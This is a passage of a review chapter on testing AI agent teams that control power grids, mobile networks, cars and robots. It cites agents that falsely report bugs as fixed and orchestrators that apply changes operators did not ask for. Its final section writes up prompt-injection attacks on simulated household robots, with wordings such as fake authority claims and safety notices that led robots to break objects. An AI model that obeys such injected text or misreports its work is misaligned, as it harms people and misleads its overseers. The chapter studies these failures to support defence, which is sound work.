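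## Simulations of agent teams running grids and other physical systems

A gate can block every unsafe command, but an agent still has to find a safe one that relieves an overloaded transformer. Researchers mostly test this ability in simulators, where they can repeat the same overload with different controllers without cutting anyone's power. The results can show that one controller performs better than another under the modelled conditions, but performance on a real grid also depends on what the model leaves out.

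### Grid-Agent

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, gave a language model the job of repairing simulated power networks. A network starts with voltages outside their range, lines above their ratings or nodes without supply, and five agents work on it in turn:

1. A topology agent reads the network data and lists the violations.
2. A planner, which is a language model, receives the list and returns a series of tool calls. Its prompt tells it to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut customers' load last.
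3. An executor checks that each call is well formed and will not crash the power-flow solver. It then applies the calls to a sandbox, a separate copy of the network model.
4. A validator runs the power-flow calculation again to see whether the violations have gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan did not help, the validator restores the copy to its earlier state, which is called a rollback, and asks for another plan.
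5. A summarizer explains the successful repair in ordinary language and saves it as possible training data.

In the transformer example, the validator would catch a plan that moves 35 kW to a neighbouring line with only 20 kW to spare. It would undo the switching in the copy, and the planner would have to rely more on the battery.

Zhang and colleagues tested the team on three standard networks with 14, 30 and 69 nodes. The hardest of the seven scenarios began with 29 violations, and in two others a fault had cut off 5 and 13 nodes respectively. They tried six models from 2025 as the planner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini repaired every case. The two smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, repaired only 63% and 44% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than 6 seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 16.

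GPT-4.1 nano cut load in only 3% of its actions, which may explain why it failed in cases that only load cuts could fix. It fixed unusually many violations per action, but that average includes only the cases it solved, which were probably the easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared the models only with each other. They write that the agents clearly outperform traditional approaches, but they tested none of those approaches and left a comparison with an optimal power flow solver to future work. Such a solver calculates the cheapest settings that respect every limit. The comparison would show whether the agents cut more load than necessary, and whether a 100% success rate is impressive or the cases were easy.

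The planner could also place a battery at a node that had none, and most of the models favoured batteries and switching. Adding a battery is reasonable in a planning study, but a control room can normally use only the batteries already connected, so some of the repairs might be unavailable in a real emergency.

### What a rollback can undo

Restoring a copy of a network model undoes a change exactly and without effort. On the real grid, switching back can't undo a customer's five-minute outage or recover the energy that a battery delivered, and it takes time. In the transformer example, moving the homes to the neighbouring line takes five minutes, and returning them probably takes about as long.

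Grid-Agent's rollback therefore makes it easy to try several plans before anyone acts. It does not help the grid recover from a bad command. To recover, the operator needs a second plan that starts from the damaged state, and Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

The sandbox can also miss unsafe intermediate states when a plan's final state is safe. Suppose a plan opens one switch and closes another. The final network is the same in either order, but opening first cuts off some homes until the other switch closes. According to the published pseudocode, Grid-Agent recalculates the power flow after every action, but only to see whether it can stop early. A version for real equipment would have to check every intermediate state against the limits.

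The same pseudocode has no rollback step and carries the altered copy into the next round whatever the result. The program that Zhang and colleagues ran may differ, but they report no test with rollback switched off, so readers can't tell how much rollback contributed to the success rates.

### With and without a solver

Rojas and colleagues compared their repair agent, GridDebugAgent, with a baseline that Grid-Agent lacks. GridDebugAgent is a single agent built on GPT-4o. It makes a change, runs a power-flow solver, reads the result and tries again, for up to 50 rounds. The baseline is a language model that proposes one action from a similar list, with no solver or second attempt. The researchers tested both on 13 cases for each of three networks, including lost lines, failed equipment and imbalances between load and generation.

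| Network | Repaired by model alone | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Violations at the start | Left by model alone | Left by GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 | 36 | 8 |
| 30 nodes | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 | 122 | 67 |
| 57 nodes | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 | 317 | 162 |

The difference is large, but GridDebugAgent had two advantages, a solver and the ability to try repeatedly, and the table does not show how much each helped.

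Larger networks were harder for the agent. Its average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest network to 42.5 on the largest, where it began to run out of rounds. Real distribution grids can have thousands of nodes.

GridDebugAgent's weaker results are not directly comparable with Grid-Agent's 100%, because the two studies used different faults, models and permitted actions. For example, GridDebugAgent could not add batteries. Neither study used an optimal power flow solver to check which cases had a solution, so some of GridDebugAgent's 22 failures may have been impossible to repair.

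Rojas and colleagues compared an agent with an optimiser for scheduling car charging, using 20 days of records from a California site. The optimiser left an average of 28 kWh a day undelivered, the least that the site's 50 kW limit allowed. An agent that called the optimiser produced the same schedules. Without the optimiser, GPT-4o left 209 kWh undelivered and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 265. GPT-4o's schedules also peaked at 77 kW on average, well over the limit.

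The agent took about 30 seconds for each day's schedule, while the optimiser alone took less than one. The agent spent the extra time reading a request in ordinary language and explaining the answer, which is useful when a person is asking. If the request comes from another program that already has the numbers ready, the orchestrator could call the optimiser directly.

### Learned controllers on shared lines

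Learned controllers avoid this delay, but they can interfere with each other. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) trains each controller separately on data from its own part of a network. When the controllers ran together, they pushed voltages past their limits because none had learned how the others' actions would affect its own area. The two correct agents at the transformer had the same problem, but here it came from training.

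The remedy was a scaling factor that coordinates the controllers' adjustments. With three controllers, a factor above about 0.5 kept the voltages in the safe range, while a lower one limited each controller's adjustments too much to correct them. The method was compared with leaving the voltages unregulated and with an optimisation model. One advantage over the model is that the controllers don't need to exchange messages once the factor is chosen.

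Another option is to train the controllers together, as *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) does for groups of car chargers. The penalties adapt during training to how well the controllers respect the limits. Across 100 simulated episodes, voltage violations were about 45% lower than with the baselines, and energy costs were up to 10.7% lower. Some violations remained, so these controllers would still need a filter or a gate.

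Learned controllers have also run on much larger networks than the language-model agents have. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025), a team of agents restored power after random outages on networks with 123 and 8,500 nodes. It restored 93–98% of the available generating capacity on the smaller network and 94–99% on the larger. The seven baselines were all other learning methods, so this study, too, lacks a comparison with a conventional optimiser.

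### A driving planner with false sensor data

*DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) used a team of agents to test and supervise a single decision-maker. The decision-maker, a small language model (Llama 3.2 11B), planned a simulated car's route through a junction without traffic lights. One agent checked each manoeuvre for safety, another falsified the sensor data, a third measured delays and harsh braking, and a recovery agent could override the planner with an emergency brake.

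The false data was either a "ghost" (an obstacle that did not exist) or a false path or speed that made a real car look more aggressive. Each scenario had 15 runs.

| Scenario | Runs with an unsafe manoeuvre flagged | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Light traffic with a ghost | 13 | 1 |
| Congested traffic | 3 | 1 |
| Congested traffic with a falsified car | 9 | 3 |
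| Conflicting traffic | 5 | 2 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 | 1 |

The false data clearly made the planner's decisions worse. The planner braked for the ghost even though the camera image showed nothing there. In three of the runs with a falsified car, it waited so long for a safe gap that the simulation timed out. Collisions also rose from one to three in 15 runs, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

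The emergency brake is also hard to judge. Srinivasan and colleagues ran no tests without it and estimated how many collisions it prevented by inspecting near misses. Many of the ghost's flags were for sudden braking or swerving, and the only recovery action available was to brake harder.

The simulator also paused while the planner worked, so the agents ran once per 100 milliseconds of simulated time, however long they took in reality. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in one second, so if a planner took a second to answer, its decision would be based on where the cars had been a second earlier. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement would not work on a road.

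### A mobile network that reads the calendar

A mobile network operates over a similar range of time scales to a grid, and its operator also has to add capacity before a peak arrives. Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience*, simulated "signalling storms", in which so many phones try to connect at once that the servers handling the requests fall behind. Phones that wait too long try again, which adds to the load.

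The design has three levels. An orchestrator turns an operator's written instructions into settings for each site. A language-model agent at the site reviews the situation every few seconds and sets a policy. An ordinary program then applies the latest policy at intervals of a second or less, without waiting for the language model. If the agent stops responding, the program can fall back on fixed rules, but none of the experiments tested this.

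The disturbance was a flood of connection requests from hijacked devices, followed by a crowd of 83,664 at an England–Brazil football match. The system should block the flood but add servers for the crowd. Chatzimiltis and colleagues scored resilience by comparing the system's state during and after each surge with its normal state, and adding a term for recovery time. The score depends on server load and queue length.

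| Controller | Resilience score | Average servers running |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 server | 64% | 1 |
| Always 8 servers | 70% | 8 |
| Always 16 servers | 99% | 16 |
| Reacts to load and queues | 68% | 2.6 |
| Fixed rules | 71% | 2.8 |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86% | 3.5 |
| Agent with GPT-5.4 Mini | 90% | 4.2 |

The agents did well because they prepared for the crowd. A server handles about 29 requests per second and the crowd sends 279, so the site needs ten servers. Servers start one at a time, so if each takes 5 seconds, going from one to ten takes 45 seconds. If a controller waits for the crowd before adding servers, its backlog grows during all of that time. Chatzimiltis and colleagues prove that no purely reactive controller, however well tuned, can avoid a backlog after such a sudden surge.

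However, only the agents had a calendar that listed the match. Without it, the fixed rules treated the crowd as an attack and turned away 14% of legitimate users. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of a language model from the value of knowing about the match. A rule that read the same calendar and looked up the stadium's capacity would be a fairer baseline.

The language model contributed an estimate of the attendance, which the calendar did not give. GPT-5.4 Mini, with its reasoning mode on, estimated about 82,000 and prepared 12 servers, and 99.8% of legitimate users connected. GPT-4o Mini had the same calendar but estimated 14,000, and only 35% of legitimate users connected. In a further test with twelve real events, the two better agents' estimates for the large events were mostly within 20% of the actual attendance. These events had already taken place, so the models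 may have learned some of the attendance figures in training, and a future match would be a better test.

GPT-5.4 Mini was accurate but slow, taking 23 seconds per decision compared with 3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It recognised the flood of hijacked devices after 29 seconds, compared with Gemini's 8. An agent that slow has little margin under the delay limit if it makes the corrections itself, but it has plenty of time to prepare for a match hours away.

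### What the simulators leave out

The tests of Grid-Agent, like the main test of Rafy's gate, used the same model to check plans and to simulate the grid. A plan that passed the check was therefore bound to work on the simulated grid, whatever errors the model contained.

Chatzimiltis and colleagues tested this kind of model error by making the servers slow down when other software was using the same computers, which the agent could not measure. In the worst case, the capacity of all 16 servers fell from 459 requests per second to 247. The agent prepared the same 13 servers for the match as before, and its resilience score fell from 98% to 76%. The score for running all 16 servers throughout also fell, by 26 points.

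*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) tested its battery controllers with 15% less solar power and 15% more load than forecast, and also with some agents out of action. The 33-node network was simple, with only one path for power to reach each node. According to the paper, learning to coordinate is much harder for agents when there are several paths.

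Januário, Cardoso and Gil (2019) studied lost communication more closely in an older experiment with real equipment, described in *A Distributed Multi-Agent Framework for Resilience Enhancement in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They built a laboratory plant with three connected water tanks, two pumps and eight small wireless devices. Remote controllers set the pumps, and simple software agents on each device monitored the sensors, messages and connections. A master agent on each device coordinated the others.

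Januário and colleagues jammed the link to the remote controllers for 100 seconds. The agents switched to simple controllers on nearby devices, which kept the water close to the last target levels they had received. The errors grew somewhat because the local controllers responded more slowly. In another test, a tank's level sensor stopped transmitting and a mathematical model supplied predicted levels instead. The predictions worked slightly better than the real sensor for one tank because they contained no noise, but worse for another because the model did not capture the outflow accurately. The baseline was the same plant in normal operation, so the experiment does not show how badly the plant would have done without the agents.

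These simulations mostly leave out operators, who might refuse a switching plan, approve it ten minutes late or accept it because the summarizer's explanation sounds convincing. Chatzimiltis and colleagues come closest to including them, with 40 written instructions that the orchestrator had to turn into settings. GPT-5.4 Mini got every setting right 94% of the time, compared with 53% for a program that matched keywords. All of its errors were changes the operator had not asked for, and the design applies them without review.

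Rare events are the hardest to cover. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) chooses actions for a simulated grid by calculating ahead from forecasts and the schedule of planned outages. These calculations leave out random outages, so a plan can depend on a line that fails a minute later. Some simulators also end the test at a blackout. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how long a controller keeps the grid running before that point, so a controller can score well without being able to restore power.

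Even a perfect record is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3%, it still has a 5% chance of passing 100 runs in a row, so a controller with no failures in 100 runs could plausibly fail once in 33 runs. If it had to act once a day, that would be about 11 failures a year.

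This calculation also assumes that the simulated cases resemble the real ones. The agents had time to prepare for the football match because it was on the calendar. Real surges in demand may be unscheduled, such as when thousands of phones reconnect at once after a blackout.

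## Experiments with faults inserted into teams of language-model agents

In most of the simulated teams, every agent worked as designed. In a control room, an agent will eventually misread a meter or drop half a message, even if nobody attacks the system. Engineers study such failures by fault insertion, which means deliberately breaking only one part and comparing the result with an undamaged run. Researchers have been doing this with teams of language-model agents since 2024, mostly on coding, maths, question answering and office tasks. None of these experiments involved physical equipment, so applying their results to the overloaded transformer is an inference.

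### One faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, inserted faults into six existing agent teams in two ways. The first method rewrites one agent's role description so that the agent still does its job but adds subtle errors. The second intercepts the agent's messages and, by default, corrupts a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others did not know.

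| Structure | Who talks to whom | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | Agents discuss the work with each other | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | A higher-level agent above others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same sub-task and can reject one that disagrees with the rest. In a chain, each agent sees only what the previous one passed on. However, the paper's conclusion gives losses for hierarchies of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, which would make them about as vulnerable as flat teams. The chain does worst in both sets of figures. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the scores themselves are out of date.

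The loss also depended on the task. It was 22.6% for writing code but only 4.7% for translation, presumably because one wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor sentence is still mostly right. A switching plan is closer to a program, since one wrong step can make it fail.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones, and some helped. In one example, an inserted error was next to a mistake the agent had already made, and when asked to fix the inserted error, the agent fixed both. Similarly, a battery setpoint of 6,000 kW would probably prompt someone to check the plan, but a setpoint of 40 kW looks normal even when the transformer needs 60.

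### When messages go missing

A much larger recent experiment produced a different ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged the messages between agents but left the agents themselves unchanged. Across more than 29,000 runs, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults, while chains completed 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

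Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults in the message that hands an agent's evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. When that message was lost, flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other two structures. When the fault hit an earlier message, such as a request for action or a reading returned by a tool, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

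The two rankings are compatible if resilience depends on whether the deciding agent has another way to get the evidence. The higher-level agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies received several versions of the answer, so it could do without one of them. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchies, losing one message could leave the higher-level agent with no evidence. Knowing that a system is a hierarchy is therefore of little help in judging its resilience until someone traces where each piece of evidence can come from.

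In matched runs, changing to a flat structure, which provides a second route, rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed cases, while changing to a better language model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

In the transformer example, the orchestrator learns from the switching agent that the neighbouring line has 50 kW to spare. If the orchestrator can also read that line's meter directly, losing the agent's message does little harm. But the two routes have to be completely separate. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault reached every path to the evidence, which is another case of common-mode failure.

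### Error amplification with and without a coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happened to the agents' own errors instead of inserting faults. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. They gave every agent structure the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

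| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Orchestrator plus messages between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed half the time. The independent team failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties of the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification no longer significantly predicted how well a team did.

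The independent team was also an extreme case, because the program that collected its members' answers joined them without comparing them or taking a vote. Its poor result is evidence for including checks, but weaker evidence for having a leader, since the debating agents had no leader and failed slightly less often than the team with an orchestrator.

The effect of coordination depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can study news, company filings and operations separately, a central orchestrator raised the score by 80.8% over a single agent. On a crafting task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Checking whether a power grid would survive the loss of any one of its lines resembles the financial task, while restoring power after a blackout, when the order of switching matters,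 resembles the Minecraft task.

### How a small error becomes a failed task

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used classification of these failures. It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. To test it, three people independently classified records of 15 runs. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, though 15 runs is a small sample for 14 categories.

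*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs. In the most common type of failure, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. The first visible symptom typically appeared five steps after the original error. Invented facts produced symptoms sooner than misread observations, which took a median of 8.5 steps, although only ten runs were of that kind.

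The team often already had the information it needed to catch the error. In 90% of 29 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team led by an orchestrator, the record contained evidence contradicting the error that no agent used. Suppose the forecasting agent misreads a two-hour peak as a one-hour peak. The battery plan, the orchestrator's approval and the message to the operator would all repeat "one hour". The weather data behind the forecast might still show a cold front that lasts all evening, but an agent would have to recheck that data to notice the mistake.

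Agents can also lose context at a handover. In Kim and colleagues' tests, agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% when an orchestrator combined the agents' work. Such omissions are dangerous because they can go unnoticed at first. Zhou and colleagues found that 76.2% of the failures that followed a partly delivered message gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, compared with 20.7% of all the failures they could classify.

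Cutting a message short can leave a valid but misleading sentence. In the transformer example, the battery agent reports, "The battery can deliver 80 kW, but it holds only 40 kWh above its reserve." If only "The battery can deliver 80 kW" arrived, it would suggest that the battery can cover the overload all evening. If the report were a form with a required field for stored energy instead of free text, the receiving program would reject the incomplete version.

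Without verification, all of these errors go uncaught. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning that the team finished normally and returned a plausible but useless answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another of the paper's cases, the agents criticised each other's work and abandoned a correct minority view as a result, so more discussion does not guarantee better checking.

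Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. In a three-agent coding chain, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0. But the inspector was never faulty in these tests, and it was checking code, where many mistakes can be found by reading. In a power grid, a power-flow calculation could do some of the inspector's work more reliably, but it would not detect a wrong forecast.

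A team can also stop too early. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent pointed out a bug, and its partner returned the same faulty code with a comment that the bug had been corrected. The first agent replied that the code looked good. False comments like this misled all six teams.

A false report of success could do more harm when agents control physical equipment. Suppose the switching agent sends its command and reports "35 kW moved to the neighbouring line", but the PLC has refused to close the switch. The orchestrator takes the report as proof and lowers the battery's output from 60 kW to 25 kW, as planned, which leaves the transformer 35 kW over its limit. To prevent this, the orchestrator should treat the job as finished only when the transformer's meter shows the lower load.

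Of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 23 ended without an answer because the agents stalled, were cut off or used up their budget. A user can ask a question again, but an electrical transformer may need a setpoint immediately, which is another reason to keep a fixed rule ready to supply one.

A faulty orchestrator can harm a team more than a faulty worker. When Huang and colleagues moved the fault from the agent that did the work to the agent that assigned it, coding scores fell further in both teams they tested, from 29.3 to 25.3 in one and from 26.8 to 22.0 in the other. A worker has little reason to doubt a clear instruction, even if it is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that, on a web-research task, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Their result concerns cost and performance rather than safety, because a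 weak orchestrator still tries to give correct instructions, whereas Huang and colleagues set up the faulty one to give wrong ones.

An orchestrator can also detect a problem without responding effectively. Magentic-One detected a problem in 41% of its failed runs, more often than the other system in the comparison, partly because its orchestrator keeps a running record of progress and uses it to flag loops. But detection did not lead to an effective response. If an orchestrator notices that it has sent the battery the same pair of opposite commands four times, that should trigger a fixed response, such as handing the battery to its local controller.

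### Finding the faulty agent

Engineers have to find a faulty agent before they can correct or replace it, and the symptom may be five or more steps from the cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people familiar with such systems read the complete records of failed runs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their first-round agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They agreed on all the uncertain cases only after discussing them.

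Language models are quicker at finding the step that caused a failure, but no more decisive. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to do this for 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, about half, two of the three agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 went to people for review. Even where all three agreed, they may sometimes have made the same mistake.

An operator with an overloaded transformer cannot wait for this kind of investigation. It makes more sense to put a simple, trusted controller in charge first and look for the faulty agent afterwards.

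Operators could practise locating faults by inserting some whose location they already know. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that drops messages, makes tools time out or delays the language model, and marks each inserted fault in the log. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes experiments that change a fact, disable one agent or, as a control, change only the style of a message. The control helps to separate the effect of a fault from the effect of a change in wording.

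### How long recovery takes

Engineers usually summarise failures and repairs in one number, availability, which is the share of time that a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, measured here from the end of one recovery to the next failure, and MTTR is the mean time to recovery. An orchestrator with an MTBF of 100 minutes and an MTTR of 5 minutes has an availability of 100/105, or 95.2%. Over a day, it fails about 14 times and is down for about 69 minutes.

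*MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025), short for "Mean Time-to-Recovery for Agentic Systems", adapts this idea to teams of agents that keep running after their reasoning has gone wrong. Recovery time includes the time taken to detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out. Possible responses include retrying a tool, making a new plan, returning to an earlier state and asking a person.

The first part, detection, is the hardest to measure. The formal definition starts timing when the system detects the fault, although the paper elsewhere counts detection as part of the recovery. Under that definition, an agent that works from a false premise for three hours and then recovers within six seconds of detection gets a score of six seconds. A failure that nobody detects is left out of the average.

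In 200 simulated runs, Or tested the measure on a program that searched news articles and flagged a fault when the best match was poor. The delays in choosing and carrying out a response were also simulated, so the results show that the calculation works but not how fast real teams recover. Median recovery time was 4.5 seconds when the system retried a tool and 12.2 seconds when a person had to approve the response, whereas the operator in the transformer example needs about five minutes.

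The paper reports a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds and 6.73 seconds between faults, and concludes that about 8% of the running time went on corrective action. The ordinary formula gives a very different picture:

6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%

so the system spent nearly half its time recovering. The 8% comes from a simpler ratio, 1 − 6.21/6.73, which Or proves is a lower bound on the share of time that the system works. It is not the share spent on repairs.

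### Why an average can hide the dangerous lapse

Even a correct average may say little about the risk to equipment. Suppose two orchestrators each have 20 lapses, with 100 minutes of normal work before each one:

| | Orchestrator A | Orchestrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lapses | 20 of 5 minutes | 19 of 1 minute, one of 81 minutes |
| Mean recovery time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Median recovery time | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
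| Availability | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lapses longer than 30 minutes | None | One |

If the transformer can carry its excess load for 30 minutes before the relay disconnects it, orchestrator A's lapses will never cause a blackout. Orchestrator B's long lapse will cause one if the overload starts early in the lapse and nothing else relieves it, even though both orchestrators have the same availability.

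The median is a worse measure here than the mean, because it ranks B as the better system. The procedure that Or gives for calculating MTTR-A uses the median, and he recommends it alongside the mean because it reduces the influence of rare, extreme delays, such as a slow human approval. That is reasonable for describing a typical recovery in an office application, but for a transformer those delays are the ones that matter.

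In one version, Or allows for variation in recovery time by replacing the mean μ with μ + kσ, where σ is the standard deviation and k = √((1 − α)/α) for a confidence level α. But Cantelli's inequality, which he uses, requires k = √(α/(1 − α)). If the mean and standard deviation are both 5 minutes and α is 95%, the published formula gives 6.1 minutes and the corrected one gives 26.8. Only the corrected formula guarantees that at least 95% of recoveries will finish within the time it gives.

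A more useful figure for a physical process would be the number of lapses that last longer than the process can tolerate. Suppose recovery times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption under which longer recoveries are increasingly rare. With a mean of 5 minutes, the chance that a lapse exceeds 30 minutes is e^(−30/5), or about 0.25%. An orchestrator with 95.2% availability has about 5,000 lapses a year, so about 12 of them would last that long. Whether any of the 12 does harm depends on the load at the time and on what the local controllers do without the orchestrator.

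The effect of a lapse also depends on what the orchestrator does during it, which availability doesn't measure because it counts only the minutes lost. If the orchestrator stops sending setpoints, the battery can keep following the last one or switch to a fixed rule. Wrong setpoints, however, may turn a small overload into a large one well before the 30 minutes are up.

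## Experiments with attacks on agent teams and industrial equipment

Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker can wait until the transformer is already overloaded, pick the message that the decision depends on, and try again if the first attempt fails. Researchers have tested such attacks in two ways. Some plant false text or data in an agent team's inputs, so that the agents misuse the access they already have. Others use AI models to attack industrial equipment, which may not have any agents of its own.

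### Where an attacker can get in

The team that protects the transformer has at least six entry points:

| Entry point | What an attack could look like |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | False readings that fit the grid model hide the overload |
| Documents and logs | A maintenance note contains text that a language model treats as an instruction |
| Messages between agents | An altered report makes the battery look fuller than it is |
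| Shared memory | A false entry, such as "neighbouring line out of service", misleads agents for days |
| Tools | An agent uses a switch that it may operate for a purpose nobody approved |
| Orchestrator | One false belief turns into consistent wrong commands for every device |

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats to agent teams in nine categories, including tools, injected text, memory and misplaced trust between agents. Generative AI drafted about 1,700 candidates, which a specialist then reviewed. The list is useful for finding places to check, but it does not measure how often an attack works.

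Some threats concern the person who approves commands. An approval screen may condense a long chain of tool calls into one harmless-looking line with one button. The operator in the transformer example might approve "Relieve transformer" without knowing that a second agent will also drain the battery below its reserve.

### A false notice in a simulated kitchen

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested prompt injection on a team of household robots in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. A published system called LLaMAR controls the robots with a language model in three roles. The planner splits the task into parts, the actor chooses each robot's next action, and the verifier judges whether a part is finished. A separate program turns the actor's text into simulator commands. All three roles ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

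The attacker could see the room and knew the robots' names, but not the system's prompts. Direct injection put false text in the task instruction, as a compromised job queue might. Indirect injection put it among a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a sign on the wall. LLaMAR cannot read signs, so Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text into the observations. A robot using a real camera would misread some signs, so the rates for indirect injection are an upper bound.

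In the first experiment, one robot had to put three food items in the fridge, and the attacker usually wanted it to break a mug and an egg. Without an attack, the robot finished its task in 7 of 10 runs. Nagaraja and colleagues tried five ways of wording the attack, each in ten runs, half through either channel:

| Wording | Share of the attacker's goal achieved | Runs with the real task finished |
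|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 35% | 7 of 10 |
| Claim of higher authority | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| Disguise as a safety notice | 65% | 2 of 10 |
| False change to the task itself | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| Imitation of a robot command | 65% | 3 of 10 |

The false change to the task stopped the robot from doing either job in nine of the ten runs, although it looks like the weakest attack. The robot treated the fridge as unusable and got stuck. A battery agent that wrongly treated its battery as out of service would also do nothing, and that inaction would be enough for an attacker during an overload.

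The model did distinguish somewhat between instructions and observations. Robots carried out 50% of the plain order's goal when the order came with the task, but only 20% when it came from the room. For the authority claim, the safety notice and the imitation command, the two channels differed by at most 10 percentage points.

A longer attack succeeded less often. To put a knife in the microwave, the robot had to complete four steps in the right order. When the attacker's text came from the room, average success across three wordings fell from 63% for breaking the two objects to 15% for the microwave. When the text came with the task, success fell only from 57% to 45%, because the planner also read the task and built the attacker's steps into its plan. An attacker who can write to an orchestrator's job queue is therefore more dangerous than one who can only leave a note beside the equipment,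 at least for attacks that need several switching steps.

In the 80 single-robot runs in this part of the study, the attack succeeded and the task failed in 44, both failed in 20, and the robot resisted the attack and finished its task in only 6. In the other 10, both the attack and the task succeeded, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed the attack.

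Some of the damage was permanent. When the task was to store a plate, a mug and a bowl, the attack broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before the robot had picked it up to store it. The robot often resumed the task afterwards, but could finish at most two thirds of it.

### How far the false text spread

For teams of two or three robots, the actor used one language model call per step, which took all the robots' observations in a single prompt and returned an action for each robot. Nagaraja and colleagues put the safety notice in only one robot's observations and recorded whether the others acted on it. The robots always appeared in the prompt in the same order.

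| Robot that received the text | Other robots that acted on it |
|---|---|
| First of two | Second robot, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Second of two | None in 5 runs |
| First of three | Second and third robots, each in 3 of 5 runs |
| Third of three | None in 5 runs |

When the first of two robots received the notice, it mostly carried on with the food while the second did the breaking. The first attempted an average of 0.6 harmful actions per run and the second 2.0. An investigator who looked only at the robots' behaviour would have taken the second out of service, even though the first had received the notice.

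Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt. They say the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the second robot's observations. This can't be quite right, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first action. The cause may instead be that the model tends to give the second robot extra work. Even when both robots received the notice in their experiments, the second attempted three times as many harmful actions as the first. Swapping the robots' places in the prompt would help settle the question.

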